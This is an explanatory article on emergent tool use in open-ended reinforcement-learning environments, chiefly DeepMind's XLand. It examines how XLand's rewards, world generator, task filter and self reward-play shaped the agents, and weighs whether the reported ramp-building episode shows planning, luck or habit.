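# Emergent tool use in open-ended training environments: XLand, POET and Minecraft

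## What counts as tool use, and when is it unrewarded?

In AI research, tool use is emergent when an agent uses an object as a means to an end and its training never specified that use. Researchers look for it mostly in simulated worlds, where they control what the agent encounters, which actions it can take and what it is rewarded for. The best-known candidates come from XLand, DeepMind's family of three-dimensional game worlds; from training procedures that generate their own challenges, such as POET and multi-agent hide-and-seek; and from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools.

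Reports of emergent tool use often say that nobody explicitly rewarded it, but that description fits several quite different training histories. The definition of "tool" is also unsettled, even among biologists, who have studied tool use in animals for much longer.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical score. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand in reinforcement learning terms. The agent is the program that controls a player. At every step it receives an observation, which in XLand consists of a first-person image of the world, whether the player is holding something, and the player's goal. The agent then issues a primitive action, one of a fixed set of commands such as move, grab,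 throw or place. Its policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into a probability for each action, and learning means changing that rule. An episode is one run from a starting arrangement to a stop, which in XLand lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

Reward is the score. In XLand the reward at step *t*, written *r<sub>t</sub>*, is 1 if the player's goal holds at that moment and 0 if it does not. Training tries to raise the expected value of

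$$\sum_{t=1}^{900} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This is an outcome reward: it pays when a goal state holds, whatever means brought it about. A designer can also pay a milestone reward for a named step along the way, such as making a pickaxe.

The formula can reward the results of tool use even though it doesn't specify a tool. Suppose the goal is to hold a sphere that lies on a ledge, and no ramp leads up. An agent that drags a cube under the ledge, climbs up and holds the sphere from step 300 onward collects about 600 points before discounting, while an agent that ignores the cube collects none. Once an agent has found this method by chance, training will tend to strengthen it. "Unrewarded tool use" can therefore only mean tool use that no part of the reward specifies. The behaviour usually still helps the agent earn an outcome reward.

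The training distribution is the range of tasks on which an agent practises, together with how often each one comes up. An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Stooke and colleagues estimate that worlds of nine tiles by nine allow more than 10<sup>16</sup> layouts, and that their goal language allows more than 10<sup>37</sup> distinct two-player games. Size alone does not make training open-ended in their sense. They reserve the term for a learning process that keeps changing the training tasks and objectives so that the agent never stops learning, and they report that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution did not produce a generally capable agent. (People also call Minecraft open-ended, more loosely, because the game leaves players to set their own goals.)

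Environment diversity is the variety of worlds, goals and other players that an agent meets. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or generates tasks based on how well the agent is doing. A training scheme can have either without the other.

### Three definitions, three cases

For decades the standard definition of animal tool use was Benjamin Beck's, from his 1980 book. *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007) quotes and criticises it. Beck defined tool use as using an "unattached environmental object" to more efficiently change the "form, position, or condition" of another thing, living or not, or of the user's own body. The user must hold or carry the tool "during or just prior to use" and must be responsible for orienting it properly and effectively.

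The computer scientists St. Amant and Horton thought "condition" far too loose. Read literally, it would count a chimpanzee putting on a hat as tool use, because the chimpanzee has changed its own condition to that of wearing a hat. Their replacement definition, published in *Animal Behaviour*, requires control over a freely manipulable external object. The user's goal must be either to alter the physical properties of a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction" or to mediate a flow of information, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick.

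Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised the older definition in 2011 to include attached objects if the user can manipulate them. The revised definition requires the user to hold and directly manipulate the tool "during or prior to use". *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues, 2026) prints the wordings side by side.

An agent that carries a cube to a designated area because its goal is for the cube to be there is not using a tool under any sensible reading of the three definitions. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, observe that the classical definitions share a triangular structure in which a subject uses a tool to affect a target. Here the agent is the subject and the cube is the target, but there is no tool. If the agent used the cube to push a second object into the area, the cube would be the tool and the second object the target.

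Standing on a cube to reach a ledge is harder to classify, and definitions of tool use disagree about it. Beck counted a chimpanzee that stacks boxes under hanging fruit as a tool user. He argued that carrying one box and climbing on it would meet his definition, so it would be odd to exclude the cleverer version. St. Amant and Horton disagree, arguing that stacking and climbing are separate behaviours and that neither is tool use on its own. They also find it hard to say what the target is, because the fruit does not change, and if the chimpanzee is the target, then mound-building animals seem to be tool users too. Finally, they argue that a long delay between stacking and climbing would violate Beck's "just prior" requirement, although the delay seems irrelevant.

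The 2011 wording drops "just", which removes that last difficulty. The accompanying catalogue has 22 modes of tool use, including one called "prop-climb". *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence* (Johnston and Røyrvik, 2020) analysed these modes across animal groups. In robotics, *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) builds on the 2011 definition and also explicitly allows static interactions between a tool and the thing it acts on, though it requires the robot to attach or secure the tool to itself.

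On any of these more permissive views, the evidence has to show that the agent moved the cube to the ledge in order to use it as a step. An agent that steps onto a cube it happened to find there is doing only what it would do with a ramp. The dispute over XLand's apparent ramp-building starts with this requirement.

Crafting a pickaxe from a menu is probably the weakest tool case of the three, though it looks like the clearest. The player issues a command, and the game replaces materials in the inventory with a pickaxe. St. Amant and Horton treat toolmaking as preparation for tool use: when a chimpanzee knocks flakes off a stone, the future tool is the target of the action. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood* lists four actions involved in creating new tools: detaching, subtracting, reshaping, and adding or combining. Menu crafting resembles the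 last of these in name, but the player does none of the physical work. Breaking rock with the finished pickaxe is a stronger case because the player holds one object and alters another with it, as all three definitions require, even if the game program handles much of the orientation that Beck had in mind.

The permissive view seems more useful for simulated agents, because people want to know whether an agent moves one thing for the sake of another, as when it moves a cube under a ledge. Physical tool use is therefore moving or holding a separate object to change something else, or to reach a goal beyond the object's own position.

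In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) complain that the most widespread definitions are so broad that they group behaviours with little in common. They prefer a narrower category, "tooling", in which the animal keeps hold of an object and controls its contact with a target. Only 81 of the 201 kinds of tool use they drew from the 2011 catalogue qualified. We also can't infer much about an animal's intelligence from whether its behaviour counts as tool use. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which tool-using woodpecker finches did no better on physical problems than finches that used no tools. After 15 years of work on a definition, Beck himself wrote that he had "not been totally successful", as quoted in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*.

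Language model developers use the term "tool use" in a second, unrelated sense, to mean that a model asks a program or service to do something, such as search the web or run Python code. These software tool calls don't involve moving an object, and in the benchmarks that Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) survey in *LOMEKWI*, the developers normally supply the tool or tell the model how to make it.

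### One command, several uses

Physical tool use is one kind of action use, meaning a purpose that a primitive action, or a short sequence of them, serves in bringing about an outcome. An agent's primitive actions are few and fixed, but each can have many uses. The same throw command can deliver an object to a teammate, clear it out of a doorway, or land it against a wall where it makes a step. Of these, only making a step is a fairly clear case of tool use.

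Animals can make similar movements for different purposes, and the purpose can determine whether a movement counts as tool use. St. Amant and Horton compare a wasp that pounds the ground with a pebble and a chimpanzee that pounds the ground with a nut. Both flatten the earth, but only the pebble is a tool, because the wasp is compacting soil around its nest while the chimpanzee is trying to open the nut. Dani and Ramsey's examples of throwing also differ in purpose. Egyptian vultures throw rocks at eggs to break them, while California ground squirrels throw material to draw a predator's attention away from a burrow.

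In XLand, some players carry a tagging gadget, which removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. Stooke and colleagues saw agents tag a player who was holding an object related to the agent's own goal. The same command could, in principle, return a mislaid object to where it began. A list of commands doesn't show these uses, because they depend on the agent's goal and on what else is in the world.

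We can only infer an agent's goal. In a post published by Oxford University Press (2012), St. Amant conceded that the terms of his definition were hard to pin down and asked whether wasps have "goals". The designer of a trained agent can at least read the reward function, but that only shows what training rewarded, not whether the agent moved the cube in order to climb on it.

### Four histories behind "never explicitly rewarded"

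Suppose an agent puts a cube under a ledge and climbs up. At least four training histories could have led to this, and readers may not be able to tell which one did from a claim that nobody explicitly rewarded the behaviour.

- The reward names the tool step. The agent earned a point in training each time it set a cube against a ledge.
- The reward names only the outcome, but training tasks require the tool. The agent earned points for holding a sphere, and in some training worlds the sphere lay on a ledge that it could reach only from a cube.
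- No training task requires or allows the tool use, and it appears at test. The agent trained where every ledge had a ramp and every cube was fixed in place, then met a ledge without a ramp and a cube that it could move.
- The behaviour came from people. The agent trained on recordings of players who put blocks under ledges, or it read in a game guide that this works.

If an agent gets a milestone reward for placing the cube, placing it is by definition not unrewarded tool use, and people call it unrewarded only when they are careless about what the reward included. Similarly, *Tool manipulation by rats (Rattus norvegicus)* describes earlier laboratory studies in which infants and animals learned to use a rake through a step-by-step protocol. Their success shows that they could learn the skill, but it is poor evidence that they would have invented it.

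The most contentious training history is one that rewards outcomes on tasks that need the tool. The agent found the method itself, since nobody told it what the cube was for. But the task designers made sure that the method would be rewarded, and the agent learned it by trial and error over a great many episodes. Stooke and colleagues note that when a goal object sits out of reach on a higher floor, the best behaviour may be to manipulate another object to get to it, so they foresaw tool use as a solution to some tasks in their task space. It seems fair to call the result discovery, so long as one adds that training selected for it. The selection pressure is weaker when tasks permit a tool without requiring it, because the agent can earn its reward by a slower route and may never use the cube.

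Tool use that first appears at test would be much stronger evidence, but it is very hard to establish. Researchers often rely on probe tasks, which they write by hand and keep out of training, and on zero-shot performance, meaning performance on a new task without further training on it. Stooke and colleagues used hand-written probe tasks in the analysis that led them to list "simple tool use" among their agents' emergent behaviours. But keeping one task out of training does not keep out every task with the same solution. When a program generates millions of worlds, some are likely to place a loose cube near a useful ledge by accident. Researchers can rule this out only by inspecting the generator or searching the training worlds, so it is not enough to state that the agent had never seen the test level.

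Behaviour can be entirely unrewarded and still not be the agent's discovery if it came from people. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* shows that the finished behaviour may not reveal where it came from. Two cockatoos, Dolittle and Kiwi, had learned to use tools provided by the experimenters. Given only a block of larch wood, Dolittle made his own tool in the fourth session without having seen any bird do it. Kiwi failed for five sessions, watched another cockatoo make tools in a single demonstration session, and then succeeded. After his first success, each bird made and used tools for 20 consecutive trials, so those trials alone could not show which bird had needed a demonstration.

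Language models can learn facts about an environment from their training text, as Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point out about Voyager, a Minecraft agent controlled by the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 had already learned from its training text that zombies drop rotten flesh, so the agent didn't need to discover this by playing.

### Discovery, and what caused it

The first question about any result is whether the agent discovered the tool use at all. Answering it requires the full reward function, the training tasks, the source of any demonstrations or text, and more than a single video. Colbourne and colleagues recount how two sightings of puffins apparently scratching themselves with sticks led to broad claims about the intelligence of seabirds. The filmed evidence was an 11-second clip in which the stick touched the bird for less than a second, perhaps by accident. If an agent ends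 up on top of a cube once, after much random shoving, that is similarly weak evidence that it discovered a use for the cube. Repeated trials help, as do controls in which the cube would be useless.

The other question is whether variety in training caused the discovery. An agent from a very diverse environment has usually also had a great deal of practice, a large network, capable opponents and a curriculum that kept its tasks at the right difficulty, any of which might be responsible. To test this, one could train otherwise similar agents on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, with the same amount of practice, and count the uses each finds for its actions. Stooke and colleagues compared their changing curriculum with uniform sampling from the same task space, and found the curriculum particularly important for learning. That comparison varies how training picks tasks but not which tasks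 are available, so it doesn't show whether a wider task space would have led the agents to more uses.

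## What did the XLand agents' training reward?

The reward in XLand depended only on relations between objects and players, such as a sphere being close to a pyramid or a cube being on a floor of a particular colour. No goal referred to a ramp, so an agent that reached a sphere by improvising a ramp received the same reward as one that walked there and arrived at the same time. The program that built the worlds also shaped training by limiting which problems the agents met, and a filter picked the tasks they practised on. The first two rounds of training also used a different reward, which rewarded agents for achieving a goal and then undoing it.

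### Worlds, objects and commands

A world starts as an empty rectangular grid, which an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills with tiles. The tiles include flat floors at six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces, and rules determine which tiles can go next to each other. The algorithm picks a square, picks a tile for it, and updates the odds for every remaining square so that later tiles will fit, repeating this until the grid is full. The generator then rescales the tiles, varies the lighting and sometimes mirrors the layout. Four walls enclose the world, and neither the walls nor the tiles move during play.

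The movable objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, in black, purple or yellow. Stooke and colleagues put 12 objects in each evaluation world, one for every combination of shape and colour, and generated training worlds in a similar way. A physics engine simulates the objects, so spheres roll down slopes.

Each player has either the tagging gadget or a freeze gadget, which works only on objects and fixes one in place for five seconds. A player could use it to stop a rolling sphere or keep an object from sliding off a ledge.

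At every step the agent sets six controls: forward or back, left or right, turn, look up or down, grab, and use gadget. These allow 2,100 combinations. XLand has no separate command for throwing or placing, so an agent has to throw an object by grabbing it, moving or turning, and letting go.

### Goals built from four relations

Every goal in XLand combines simple statements about the world, each true or false at a given moment. The statements use four relations.

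| Relation | When it is true | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| near(a, b) | a and b are at most one metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall) | 54 |
| see(a, b) | b is in player a's field of view or, if a is an object, nothing blocks the line between their centres | 74 |
| on(a, b) | a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour | 66 |
| hold(a, b) | a player holds an object with its beam | 18 |

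A goal can negate any statement, and it can join statements with "and" and "or". The evaluation games, which the training games resembled, allowed up to three alternatives per goal and up to three statements in each alternative. The reward for goal *g* in state *s* is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \left[ \min_j \phi_{ij}(s) \right]$$

where φ<sub>ij</sub>(s) is 1 if statement *j* of alternative *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum acts as "and", because one false statement brings an alternative down to 0. The maximum acts as "or", because one satisfied alternative is enough.

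Stooke and colleagues give an example goal with two alternatives. The agent can hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or it can be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Suppose the agent is holding the purple sphere on the far side of the room from the yellow one, with an empty-handed opponent in view. The reward is

$$\max[\min(1,0),\ \min(0,1,1)] = \max[0,0] = 0$$

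because the agent isn't near the yellow sphere and both alternatives require that. Now the agent carries the purple sphere over to the yellow one and loses sight of the opponent on the way. The reward becomes

$$\max[\min(1,1),\ \min(1,0,1)] = \max[1,0] = 1.$$

If the agent arrives at step 251 and stays there, it collects 650 points before discounting. If it drops the purple sphere while the opponent is still out of view, the reward immediately returns to 0.

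Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a point 100 steps away, or about 13 seconds, was worth 0.37 of an immediate point, and one 300 steps away was worth 0.05. A slow method was still better than failing, but agents had a strong incentive to prefer quick ones.

XLand's goal language meant that agents were rewarded for handling objects in a great many games. Of the 212 statements that Stooke and colleagues list, 198 refer to at least one movable object. Ninety of them are about whether an object is near another object or on a floor, so their truth can change only if an object moves. Sometimes gravity or another player will move it, but often the agent has to. An agent that builds a ramp is therefore using a behavior that training often rewarded, picking up objects and carrying them, for a new purpose.

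The goal language can't describe structures. The relation "on" applies only to floors, so no goal can require a player to stand on a cube or one object to rest on another. No statement refers to ramps, ledges or heights. None refers to slabs either, although the worlds contained them, so moving a slab could earn reward only by affecting something else, such as the route to a goal object. Moving a slab is therefore better evidence than moving a cube that an agent uses objects as means to a goal, though an agent could also pick up a slab simply because it had learned to pick things up.

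Some goals do come close to specifying the result of tool use. If a goal requires that the black cube not "see" the purple cube, the agent can succeed by placing a third object between them or by pushing one of the cubes behind a wall. The reward depends only on whether the line of sight is blocked, so using an object as a screen would be tool use that isn't itself rewarded.

Later environments kept much of this design. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's 2023 successor project, adds rules that change how objects behave, but its agents still receive reward only when the goal holds. XLand-MiniGrid, a gridworld that *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for its experiments, also draws goals from a fixed list of relations.

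### Every training target had a route to it

An agent needs to make its own ramp only if it can't otherwise reach its target. The world generator kept such targets out of training. After placing the tiles, it found the largest connected area of exposed floor, treated that as the playable area, and put objects there at floor level. When it fitted a world to a game, it also made sure that every player, object and floor in the goals was present and exposed in that area, so agents could reach even a sphere on a high floor without making a ramp.

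Without such a rule, cut-off areas would probably be common. To estimate how many layouts were possible, Stooke and colleagues assigned random heights to the squares of small grids and checked whether a player could travel from every square to every other. Only about 0.07% of the five-by-five grids they used to count nine-by-nine worlds passed. This figure is only a rough guide to how much the rule excludes, because the real generator doesn't pick heights this way and can confine play to the connected part of a layout.

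Stooke and colleagues state that a world with no ramp to the target's floor could not occur in training. The probe task in which an agent appears to build a ramp was therefore a new kind of problem for it, not just a new map. They also report that training contained no inescapable regions, so agents had no experience of falling into pits they could not leave.

Still, the rule doesn't show that objects were useless for climbing during training. It guaranteed a route, but the route could be long. Many of the evaluation worlds came from an evolutionary process that made navigation progressively harder, and the proposed training worlds came from a similar procedure. In the evolutionary process, a separate agent with one fixed goal trains on a growing set of worlds. The program alters an existing world slightly and has the agent play 100 episodes in it. It keeps the new world only if the agent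 scores in at least one episode but in fewer than half. The worlds it kept had long paths, forks and ledges narrow enough to fall from. In such a world, a slab that happened to land against a ledge could have given an agent a shortcut, and taking it would have earned more reward.

The agents trained for long enough that even rare accidents could have happened many times. According to DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks. At 900 steps an episode, that is about 220 million episodes, so an accident that happened once in a million episodes would have happened about 220 times. The rewards may not have been large enough, or the accidents consistent enough, for the agent to learn from them, but we can't assume that it first encountered a makeshift step in the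 probe.

The same agents played about 700,000 games in only 4,000 worlds, few enough for a program to search for objects lying near useful ledges. The XLand paper doesn't report a search of the worlds or of the recorded play. Its description of the generator shows that training never required an agent to climb on an object to reach a target, but not whether training sometimes rewarded an agent for doing so.

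### A filter for tasks at the right difficulty

Most tasks in so large a space are useless to a particular agent at a particular time. If it always succeeds, or never does, it has little to learn from. XLand's automatic curriculum, which Stooke and colleagues call dynamic task generation, therefore tests each proposed task before training on it. It estimates how the agent performs from ten episodes, and does the same for a control policy that picks its actions at random. The task enters training only if it passes three tests:

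- **The agent has not already mastered it.** The chance that the agent's total reward *R*<sub>π</sub> exceeds a ceiling *m*<sub>s</sub> must be below *m*<sub>solved</sub>.
- **The agent can make some headway.** The chance that *R*<sub>π</sub> exceeds the control policy's reward by more than a margin *m*<sub>&gt;</sub> must be above *m*<sub>&gt;cont</sub>.
- **Random play is not enough.** The control policy's expected reward must be below *m*<sub>cont</sub>.

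Stooke and colleagues illustrate the tests with strict settings. The ceiling is 450 points and *m*<sub>solved</sub> is 0.1, the margin is 2 points and *m*<sub>&gt;cont</sub> is 0.9, and the limit on random play is 5 points. With ten episodes, estimates come in steps of 0.1, so "above 0.9" means all ten episodes and "below 0.1" means none. The agent must therefore beat random play by more than 2 points in every episode and never collect more than 450 of the 900 points.

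Suppose the agent beats the control policy by the required margin in half of its episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance that it does so in all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.001.$$

The strict filter would almost always reject a task that the agent can solve half the time, even though such a task might seem ideal for learning. The filter was much looser at the start. The paper gives 0 as the initial value of *m*<sub>&gt;cont</sub>, so one good episode out of ten was enough.

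| Chance that the agent beats the control policy in one episode | Chance of passing if one good episode in ten is enough | Chance of passing if all ten must be good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | nearly 0 |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

The first row matters most for tool use. If the generator had produced some worlds without ramps, and an agent had reached the target by luck once in a thousand episodes, even the loose filter would have let such a task through only about 1% of the time. As the agent improved, the task would have become much more likely to pass. The curriculum therefore strengthens abilities that an agent already shows occasionally, but rarely gives it tasks that it can't yet solve at all. The first few successes have to come from something else, such as chance or a skill learned on easier tasks.

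The thresholds changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared them on held-out validation tasks. When one agent did at least as well as another on every tracked measure and clearly better overall, the program copied its network and settings over the weaker agent's. It then adjusted some of the copied settings at random; *m*<sub>&gt;cont</sub>, for example, could move up or down by 0.1. This procedure, called population based training, selected for score, as the reward did, and never checked how an agent had obtained its score.

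Over the five generations, the filter shifted training towards harder games. From the third generation onwards, agents faced stronger opponents and more competitive games, with fewer alternative ways to earn reward. They also faced more tasks in which several statements had to change before they earned any reward. Since most statements involve objects, these later tasks probably required agents to handle objects more, although Stooke and colleagues don't measure that directly.

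### Self reward-play: a reward for doing and undoing

Early in training, an agent's safest policy may be to leave the world alone, though it then discovers little. The agent doesn't observe its own reward and has to judge from the image whether its goal holds. If the goal does hold, disturbing the world may reduce its reward.

For the first two of the five generations, the team therefore used what they call self reward-play. It replaces the ordinary reward with

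$$r^{\mathrm{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

which is 1 whenever the goal switches from unmet to met, or from met to unmet, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goal is to have the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. An agent that brings them together at step 100 and leaves them there until the end, at step 900, gets 801 points of ordinary reward, one for every step, but only 1 point under self reward-play. If it separates them at step 150, it stops getting ordinary reward but gets a second point under self reward-play, and it can get a third by bringing them back together. The discount factor also drops to zero each time the objects are brought together or separated, so rewards beyond the next switch don't count, and the agent does best by making that switch as soon as possible.

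Stooke and colleagues compare this to a contest in which one player tries to satisfy the goal and the other tries to negate it, with the same agent taking both roles in turn. This helps the agent explore because it sets its own next problem. If it has just separated two objects, for example, there is some reason to expect that it can bring them back together.

Self reward-play depends on a task's goal, not on novelty or surprise, so it isn't quite an intrinsic reward. It still doesn't specify any tool or structure, but it rewards disturbing objects in a way that the ordinary reward does not. Throwing is a quick way to end a state in which two objects are near each other, or in which an object is on a certain floor. An agent trained like this might well learn to throw things around when it finds nothing better to do.

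That makes self reward-play a possible source of the object-throwing that Stooke and colleagues later saw in their ramp probe, where the agent came from the fifth generation. The fifth generation trained on the ordinary reward, so the habit would have had to survive several rounds of training. There is a plausible route for this. Every generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before, a technique called distillation. For the first 4 billion steps, training penalised the new agent for differing from its teacher, using the loss

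$$(1-r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^{\mathrm{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t\right]$$

in which the KL term measures how far the new agent's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The factor in front is 0 whenever the goal held on the previous step. A new agent therefore copied what its teacher did while *not* earning reward. If a second-generation agent threw objects about when it was stuck, this loss would have passed on exactly that behaviour.

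The paper doesn't test this link. The explanation fits how the agents were trained, but so do others. For example, ordinary reward alone could have encouraged throwing in games where an agent earns points by keeping an object away from an opponent. Testing the link would require comparing how often agents trained with and without self reward-play throw objects when throwing doesn't help, and tracking those counts across generations.

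### What the five generations and the ablations measured

The best agent at the end of each generation became a teacher and an opponent for later agents. The pool of other players started with one policy that did nothing and one that acted at random, and then grew.

Stooke and colleagues measure progress in two ways. Participation is the percentage of test tasks in which an agent earns any reward. The normalised score is an agent's reward divided by an estimate of the best available reward, which they calculate from a mixture of trained agents. They report percentiles of this score across tasks. A 10th percentile of 23%, for example, means that the agent scores at least 23% on nine tasks out of ten.

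After two generations of self reward-play, the selected agent had 91% participation but a 10th percentile score of only 23% and a median of 79%, as one would expect from a reward for reaching a goal and then leaving it. Training switched to ordinary reward in the third generation. By the fifth, participation had reached 95%, the 10th percentile 82% and the median 112%. (Scores can exceed 100% because the benchmark comes from other trained agents rather than a perfect score.) The tasks on which the agent still got no reward were ones even a person couldn't solve, such as forcing an opponent to hold something.

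Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, removing components and training again, to find out which parts of the method mattered. Early in training, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps with the full method, which included dynamic task generation and self reward-play. Removing dynamic task generation, the zero discount at each switch, or self reward-play reduced participation significantly. With all three removed, the agent didn't learn any meaningful policy.

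The later-training comparison used the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps, with a setup like the third generation's. Replacing population based training with a simple sweep over eight agents cut the best agent's performance by about 20%. Also replacing the network's goal-attention module, which estimates the value of each alternative in a goal separately, reduced it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation had the largest effect, reducing performance by about 65%. In a separate test, the team kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth did better for the same amount of further training, so its advantage didn't come simply from more training.

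These ablations had large effects on score, but none measured how often an agent threw an object, stood on one or used one to move another. Removing dynamic task generation would probably have reduced tool use too, if only because an agent that can barely reach its goals is unlikely to improvise a ramp. We can't tell from the scores whether it would have reduced tool use more than the agents' other abilities.

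## Did the XLand agents learn to build ramps?

At least once, an XLand agent reached a high floor by walking up a slab that it had thrown against the edge and then frozen in place. It is much less clear that the agents had learned to build ramps, because Stooke and colleagues don't report how often the agent managed this, and in their list of results it never scored on the climbing task that seems to match the episode.

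### The pyramid episode

The agent's goal was to be near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. No ramp led to that floor, a situation the world generator ruled out in training. The agent carried the freeze gadget.

The agent first moved around a red block, apparently looking for a ramp, and then threw objects about. Around five seconds into the two-minute episode, a slab it had thrown landed partly on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there. A moment later it saw the pyramid ahead, with the frozen slab leading up towards it like a ramp. The agent's estimate of future reward rose rapidly, and it walked onto the slab and reached the pyramid.

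Stooke and colleagues offer two interpretations of the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under one of the objects. Every target in training had a route to it, so an agent that saw no ramp would usually have done well to keep looking. Or the throwing may have been a general habit of creating disorder when the agent didn't know what to do, which may have come from self reward-play. Under both interpretations, the agent wasn't trying to make a ramp when it threw the slab, although elsewhere in the paper Stooke and colleagues cite the same episode as successful ramp building.

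DeepMind's blog post includes several clips in which the same agents use objects to reach the pyramid in different ways. In one, the player lifts a purple cube with its beam. DeepMind calls these "glimpses of tool use". It also reports that agents used objects to block lines of sight and to retrieve other objects. It acknowledges that the agents' intentions are hard to determine, because the behaviours often look accidental even though they occur consistently. Neither the post nor the paper gives a count, so "consistently" could mean most of the time or just more than once.

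### Conflicting results on the tool-use tasks

The team wrote 42 probe tasks and recorded whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state in each. The agent did so in 36 of them, but in only one of the three whose names mention tool use.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Did it ever earn reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor where the target object is | No |
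| Tool Use Gap 1 | Reach an object despite a gap in the floor | Yes |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | The same, with a bigger gap | No |

Tool Use Climb 1 sounds very much like the pyramid task. If it is the same task, the "no" conflicts with the episode above, because one such success would have been recorded as a "yes".

The result for Tool Use Gap 1 is also hard to reconcile with the text of the paper. Stooke and colleagues list gap tasks among the failures, as an example of tasks on which the agent never received any reward. The agent has to build a ramp to reach a target across a chasm, but the agents fall in and can't get out. The team suggests that the agents act as if they can't get trapped because training contained no inescapable regions.

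Perhaps this passage describes only the bigger gap. Or the agent may have earned its reward on the smaller gap without crossing it. Players hold objects with a beam, so an agent might have been able to pull the target over a narrow gap. That would satisfy the goal of being near the object, but it wouldn't be physical tool use, because the agent would have moved only the target.

A third problem concerns tasks that need several ramps. The paper reports that the agent fails on hand-written tasks that require it to climb through several inaccessible floors. But the list, which the team presents as complete, contains no task described this way and only one tool-use task that involves climbing.

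In 2021, readers of the paper asked publicly whether the tool use was real or DeepMind had picked flattering clips. One of the two explanations they suggested was a typo in the table. In support, they pointed to a bar chart in DeepMind's post that shows an agent's results on six hand-written tasks after 1, 38 and 152 billion steps of training. One of the six is labelled "Tool use", and the agent appears to have earned some reward on it. But the label doesn't specify which of the three tool-use tasks it means. If it is Tool Use Gap 1, the chart is consistent with the table and is not evidence about climbing.

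The other suggestion was that the agent can sometimes build one ramp but fails when it needs several. Tool Use Climb 1 would then be one of the tasks with several floors, which would explain the "no". This explanation fits the text well, but it means the pyramid task is missing from the list, even though DeepMind describes that task as a hand-authored probe task.

Someone may instead have swapped the results of Tool Use Climb 1 and Tool Use Gap 1, which are in adjacent rows. This simpler mistake would explain more of the evidence, because the agent would then have succeeded at climbing, as in the pyramid episode, and failed at both gaps, as in the text. It seems the most likely explanation, but it is only a guess. Neither the paper nor the blog post mentions the conflict, and a swap still wouldn't explain why the tasks with several ramps are missing.

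Even a corrected table would show only that the agent succeeded at least once. The bar chart doesn't give a success rate either, because different rates can produce the same average reward. An agent that reaches the pyramid after ten seconds and stays there for the rest of the episode collects about 825 of the 900 available points. If it does this in a quarter of its episodes and fails in the rest, it averages about 206 points. An agent that succeeds every time but takes more than a minute and a half to reach the pyramid would get the same average.

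An agent that failed a task on the list might still learn it with practice. One of the other failed tasks was to lead another player to a particular floor. After 100 million more training steps on that task, which took about half an hour, the agent could do it consistently. Similar practice might well produce an agent that climbs reliably, but that agent would have trained on a task that required the tool. The pyramid episode is interesting because the agent had no such practice.

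### Planning, luck or habit?

There are at least three ways to explain how the slab became a ramp:

- **Planned construction.** The agent threw the slab in order to make a way up.
- **A lucky throw, then recognition.** The agent wasn't trying to make a ramp, but it recognised that the slab had landed somewhere useful, froze it for that reason, and climbed.
- **A general habit.** When stuck, the agent throws objects, freezes some of them and walks towards its target whenever it can. Now and then this gets it up a ledge.

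The main evidence that the agent planned the ramp is how quickly it succeeded, along with signs that it could throw objects on purpose. In another hand-written task, the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning points while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and then tried to block it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the episode. Throwing a slab upwards and then freezing it is a similar sequence. However, the sphere was named in the goal, while the slab was only a means of reaching the pyramid, so being able to control the sphere doesn't imply being able to plan a ramp.

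Quick success in a published example is weak evidence of planning, because the team could choose which episode to publish. Repeated success doesn't require planning either. Suppose that only 2% of an agent's throws happen to leave a usable ramp, and that it throws something every five seconds. It then gets 24 throws in an episode, and the chance that at least one of them works is

$$1 - 0.98^{24} \approx 0.38.$$

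An agent like this would make a ramp in more than a third of its episodes without trying to. The 2% figure is hypothetical, but the example shows that behaviour can look accidental and still occur consistently.

The failures with several ramps count somewhat against planning. If chance gets the agent up one floor in 38% of episodes, it would get the agent up two in about 14% and up three in about 5%, even if every floor had loose objects and the agent had as much time on each as on the first. The actual rates would be lower, since the agent would have less time left and might find nothing to throw on the next floor. An agent that understood what the slab was for could carry another object up with it. It might still fail, because the discount factor makes distant rewards worth little, but planning should produce at least some successes, while luck would produce very few.

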